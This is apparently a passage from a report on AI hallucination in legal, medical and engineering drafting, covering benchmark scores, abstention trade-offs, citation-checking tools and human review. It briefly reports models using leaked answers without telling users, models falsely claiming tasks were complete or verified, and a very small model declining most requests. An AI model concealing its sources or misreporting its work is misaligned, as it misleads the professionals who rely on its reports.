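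Fable 5.2 shows the clearest improvement. Its row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 still got 79 percent right. It gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it could answer more of the questions. When it didn't have the answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time, despite the instruction in the prompt.

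Results sometimes differ between testers. Anthropic reports a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of the benchmark, while Artificial Analysis's figures imply 43 for Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model. Safeguards may explain some of the gap, since Mythos has fewer restrictions and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the earlier Fable 5 sent 9 percent of the questions to an older model. The choice of questions and settings could account for some of the rest.

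### Training for abstention and its cost

Developers can train models to abstain, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the best evidence that this works. Its hallucination rate on the revised test is 4 percent, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's overall gains to lower hallucination. So a leading model can learn to stop guessing almost completely, at least on short factual questions.

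Argon's caution has a price. The three best net scores on the revised test are 67, 65 and 64, and all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. With a hallucination rate of 4 percent, Argon could stay at or below 64 only if it answered no more than about 65 percent of the questions correctly:

0.65 − 0.04 × 0.35 ≈ 0.64

Argon therefore left roughly a third of the questions or more without a full correct answer, compared with 21 percent for Fable 5.2. But it gave fewer than 4 wrong answers per 100, while Fable gave 12. A lawyer who has to find every authority might prefer Fable, but someone filling in doses should probably prefer Argon, because Fable would score below zero if each error lost 9 points.

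A low hallucination rate alone is not enough, however. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8 percent, presumably because it declines most requests. It would invent few citations in a brief, but it would probably also supply few real ones.

Older tests show the same trade-off in different proportions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had an error rate of 12.1 percent on a set of factual questions in many languages, the lowest of the models compared, and answered "Unsure" to 55.2 percent. The model rejected false premises 80 percent of the time, up from 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but still went along with about one in five.

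When a model has search, it can make far fewer errors while giving only slightly fewer correct claims. In 2025 OpenAI checked answers on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. Its GPT-5 reasoning model got 4.5 percent of its claims wrong, against 12.7 percent for the older o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error fell from 22.0 to 4.8 percent. The average answer contained 7.2 correct claims instead of 7.7. For most users, the drop in errors would be worth losing half a correct claim per answer. But these were everyday questions, and a specialist asking about an obscure clause is more likely to need the claim that the model leaves out.

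Whether developers choose this trade depends partly on what earns them credit. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it made much the same case against unpenalised guessing as Kalai and colleagues. Its main ranking now gives a little credit for avoiding wrong answers. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists the weights as 10 percent for accuracy on the benchmark's questions and 5 percent for avoiding hallucination. A developer therefore gains more by teaching a model more facts than by training it to decline to answer when it lacks them.

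### What honesty requires of a drafting tool

A chatbot answering one question abstains by declining to answer. If a drafting tool refused to complete a whole form, it would be useless, but inventing missing values to fill every field would be dangerous. The tool can instead leave one value blank and finish the rest, as Gemini did in the Australian medication test.

Honesty also requires the tool to show where each specific detail came from. A dose could come from the recording, the patient's chart or the model's memory, and the doctor needs to know which. Current models do not reliably disclose their sources. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks whose files included the solution, and the model used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. This is not fabrication, because the answers were real, but a model that copies a correct solution without saying so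 may also guess a load rating without saying so.

A real source can also mislead if it barely supports the claim it is cited for. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from a biology exercise, that Mythos 5.2 cites literature with "only shallow contextual relevance". An honest tool would indicate how far a paper supports the point, which is harder than confirming that the paper exists. It should also mark uncertain claims in the draft, next to the relevant sentences, because a warning in the chat window is lost when the user copies the text into a brief.

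The tool should also not claim to have checked something it hasn't. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 counted false claims that a task was complete or verified, and found fewer than in earlier models. This may be the most important kind of honesty for professionals, since an assurance like the one Schwartz received can persuade someone not to check for themselves.

Some tests have begun to penalize fabrication heavily. In the current version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, graders compare each piece of work with the source documents and give no credit if they find even one material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This is much closer to how a court would treat a brief than a score that averages good and bad citations.

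Commercial pressure may still favour the fuller draft. A specification with six blanks takes longer to finish than one with six plausible numbers, and a buyer watching a short demonstration could easily think the tool that filled in the numbers was better.

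## What checking catches and what it misses

As long as drafting tools don't reliably mark where they lack information, someone else has to find the false details. Looking up a citation takes seconds and can show that a case doesn't exist, but not whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument. A citation lookup also doesn't help verify a dose.

### Does the source exist?

CourtListener is a free database of US court records run by the Free Law Project. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a tool that checks case citations against the more than 18 million in that database. A user can submit up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. The software then does three things:

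1. It finds everything that looks like a case citation and splits it into volume, series and page.
2. It standardises the name of the series, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644".
3. It looks up the first 250 citations and returns a code for each, with the record of any case that matches.

| Code | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One match | Whether the brief gives the right case name |
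| 300 | Several matches | Which case the writer meant |
| 400 | No such series, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Whether someone invented it or mistyped it |
| 404 | Correct form, no match | Whether the case is invented or just missing from the database |
| 429 | Over the limit, not looked up | Everything |

The numbers in a citation can match a real case with a different name, so the user has to check the name too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the numbers belong to Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. UNC Law Library reports that the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. In 2023 both databases also added the full text of the fake Varghese decision, because Judge Castel had attached it to his order, and removed it within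 days.

Checkers can also make the opposite error and flag a real source as fake. In an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' study, CourtListener could not find 129 correct citations. An AI checker built on Qwen3.5 called 65.9 percent of them hallucinated, and one built on GPT-5 called 24.0 percent hallucinated. The GPT-5 checker used other sources to confirm 24 of the rest and left 60 undecided, which is the right answer when there isn't enough evidence. The lookup tool also skips statutes, law journals and short forms such as "id.", so a clean result doesn't show whether those are real.

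Scientific catalogues have gaps too. Rao and Callison-Burch used their retrieval program to fetch records for 1,131 versions of papers they knew to be real. It returned a valid record for 84.4 percent overall, but for only 49.4 percent in medicine, where paywalls and mismatched titles interfered with retrieval. Naser rechecked 75 references that his software had rejected and found that 8 were real.

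Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real, as Schwartz did, is a much worse check. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models web search and asked them to check 100 references, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56 percent by rejecting nearly everything, including all 50 invalid references and 88 percent of the valid ones.

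Agreement between models is more informative. In Naser's audit, 95.6 percent of the works that at least three models cited were real. But the works that several models cite tend to be famous papers, which specialists need the least help finding.

### Does the source support the claim?

Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case" because a source can be on the right subject and still not support the sentence that cites it. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

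A citation is weak evidence that the source supports the statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of the responses from seven models. It also describes work by van Dort and Heuss showing that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

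Checking whether a source supports a claim can be partly automated. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. Each of 14 model configurations then read the passage and the cited text and judged whether the cited text supported the passage. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations that Verma had replaced with an unrelated case, but did much worse when Verma had changed only the page number within the right case.

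| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Good citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Good citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two of them point to the wrong page. At the rates for briefs, Gemini would on average catch about 1.7 of the errors (2 × 0.827) and wrongly flag about 4.5 good citations (38 × 0.119). A lawyer who read only the six or so flagged passages would save a lot of time, but would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one error (if the model's misses are independent).

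Verma's test measures misrepresentation only indirectly. Some apparent misses may have been correct answers, since a case may support the point on another page and three legal analysts agreed with his labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time. In the newer version of their test, Liu and colleagues also planted false statements of what cases had decided. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 83.2 percent of these, 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers. Its overall scores imply that only about 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Half of the excerpts from briefs in the test had errors, so that share would probably be lower for ordinary briefs.

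### Is the value right?

A dose or a load has no citation to look up, so checkers usually compare it with something else. Each type of comparison misses a particular kind of error.

A dose-range alert compares the dose with the normal limits for the drug. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) describes an AI note that got a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, wrong. If, for example, the doctor said 500 mg twice a day and the note says 1,000 mg twice a day, the alert would not go off, because both are ordinary adult doses. It would catch 10,000 mg, but a doctor would probably have noticed that anyway.

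Comparing the note with the recording would catch that error, provided the recording still exists. But it can fail when the doctor changes their mind aloud. *One note in three* is an audit of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. *One note in three* (2026) found a failure that published lists of scribe errors did not cover, in which the note recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it. If a doctor says "1,000 mg, no, let's stay at 500", software that searches the transcript for "1,000 mg" will find it. (The audit saw this in only one consultation, though in two of the products.)

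A correct dose can also come with a false reason. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening blood sugar control. A reader could have caught the error only by reading the full record, which showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose and had not yet had the repeat blood test.

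In engineering, a program can recalculate the design. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, had models design beams, trusses and frames, then checked the designs with conventional structural software and sent any violations back for repair. Compliance with the building code rose from 56.8 to 98.6 percent over 44 cases. The same check can approve a safe design for the wrong structure. Suppose the model enters a span of 6 metres for a simply supported beam that actually spans 8. Under an even load, deflection grows with the fourth power of the span, while the permitted deflection grows only in proportion to it:

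true share of the limit = calculated share × (8 ÷ 6)³ ≈ calculated share × 2.37

A beam that appears to deflect by 60 percent of the permitted amount would actually deflect by about 142 percent of it. A range check would miss the error because six metres is a normal span, and rerunning the same input file would give the same wrong answer. A second engineer would catch it by starting again from the drawings. Luo and colleagues' system shows the user a sketch of the structure before it calculates, because models sometimes confuse a span with the total length or get the direction of a load wrong.

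### How many errors people catch

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors. Of the doctors, 75 percent considered the drafts safe.

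This was a small simulation, and doctors might read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the reply, or less carefully at the end of a long day. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a signature makes a draft safe. Missing information is probably even harder to catch because, as *For the record* points out, the reviewer has to notice that something is absent.

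There seems to be no comparable published experiment on practising lawyers. A survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), found that those who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who had come across none. Finding fabricated citations may teach people to check, but students who already check carefully would also find more of them. For engineers, the ACEC Research Institute interviews describe professional judgement as the main safeguard but give no figures for how often it catches an error.

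Trust probably matters because it determines how much people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers instead of people. When told that the drafter made errors 3 percent of the time, though the true rate was 30 percent, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, it always looked something up. People may behave differently, but a lawyer whose last twenty AI drafts were clean has a similar reason to skip the next check.

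Lawyers have also blamed a lack of time for unchecked citations, according to Liu and colleagues. The researchers found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which makes checking slower. Newer models were not always more accurate, either. GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57 percent of its case citations, compared with 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version.

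### Whether review cancels the time saved

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by 164 emergency clinicians who worked both with and without an AI scribe. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, but the difference was not significant. They finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier, apparently because they started them sooner.

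Replies to patients look less promising. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave doctors with more editing. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4 percent of the drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered.

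If a legal brief has 30 citations and reading each cited passage takes six minutes, checking that the passages support the brief's claims takes three hours. Looking up all 30 citations to confirm they exist takes a minute or two. A lawyer who finds cases by reading them has done most of the three hours of reading by the time the draft exists, but someone still has to do it for an AI draft. Comparing only drafting times therefore overstates how much time AI saves.

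### Certification and disclosure

Courts have mostly responded by making signers promise more explicitly that their citations are real. In May, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) added a line to the state's filing rule, which took effect on 15 June. Everyone who signs a filing, including non-lawyers, now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify their authorities, and a Texas proposal would cover fabricated quotations and holdings as well as citations.

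The usual objection to Florida's new promise, that it repeats an existing duty, is mostly right, since lawyers already had to make a reasonable inquiry or have good grounds for what they filed. But the older promise of good grounds is only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new one has no such qualification, so on its face an honest belief that a fake case was real is no longer a defense, although the court can still consider it when choosing a penalty. The explicit wording may also help people without lawyers, who are less likely to know what the general duty implies. "Accurately cited" may not cover a real case that doesn't support the point.

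It is too early to judge the rule by the number of court cases, because decisions often come months after the filings they concern. But there is reason to doubt that it will work on people who already know the rules, as Williams did in Mississippi.

On the same day, the Florida court told lower courts to stop requiring people to disclose AI use or to certify AI-assisted filings separately. It called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of different duties. Disclosure is meant to show a judge or an editor which documents need a closer look, but it can bring suspicion on honest users while careless ones say nothing. Mandatory disclosure did not expose the non-existent citations that Bienz and colleagues found, for instance. Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, because a label that nearly everyone should attach can't help a judge decide which brief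 to check. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work.

Conferences and preprint archives can look up every reference at submission, a check that doesn't depend on authors' honesty. Final checks at the 2026 ACL conference found fakes that reviewers had missed. But automatic rejection would be a mistake, because most of the papers that software flagged in Sakai and colleagues' audit had no confirmed fake. A better policy would let authors produce the source, and penalize only references that a person has confirmed are invented.

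Professional bodies generally hold the signer responsible. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association and several states telling lawyers to understand what AI can and can't do before using it for clients. Engineers also stay responsible for their work, and one public client told ACEC, "I care whether the answer is right". This arrangement makes it clear to the client whom to blame. But *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* objects that formal responsibility is not the same as effective oversight. Clinicians answer for text they did not fully write, and the text may not show what has been changed or left out.

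### Signers or developers

Signers know the patient, the case or the building, so only they can judge whether a real court decision helps the client. A court or licensing board can punish them for errors, which gives them a reason to avoid bad tools. But a signer can't tell from a finished page which numbers came from a recording and which the model filled in, and the doctors in Biro's study show how much a reader can miss.

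Developers are better placed to deal with that part. A legal tool could look up every citation before showing the draft, and the Free Law Project already offers a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener. A scribe could link each dose to the moment in the recording where the doctor said it and leave the field empty if there is none. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) similarly treats hallucinations as inherent and points reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims. These features leave less for a person to find unaided. So does correcting references against database records, which worked well in Rao and Callison-Burch's test.

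*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that false output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, and that this changes the analysis of liability. The same reasoning applies to lawyers, who can also foresee the risk. Developers can object that they don't know what a user will do with an answer, and that a general chatbot can't identify the patient a dose is for. If a model can attach a citation to a statement that came from somewhere else, a visible link may mislead the signer into trusting the statement and reading no further.

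The most workable way to divide responsibility is probably by the kind of check. A vendor selling a tool for briefs or clinical notes should be responsible for making sure that the cited source exists, that the link leads to the passage the tool actually used, and that an empty field stays empty. The signer should be responsible for making sure that the source supports the point and that the value suits the case. The signer would still have a duty to the court or the patient, but a law firm would have grounds to complain when a product sold for legal research invents a case.

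Vendors would need access to the records, which is expensive in the United States. Liu and colleagues note that page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query. People without lawyers, who account for most of the known court cases, can least afford this. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian decision describes checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".
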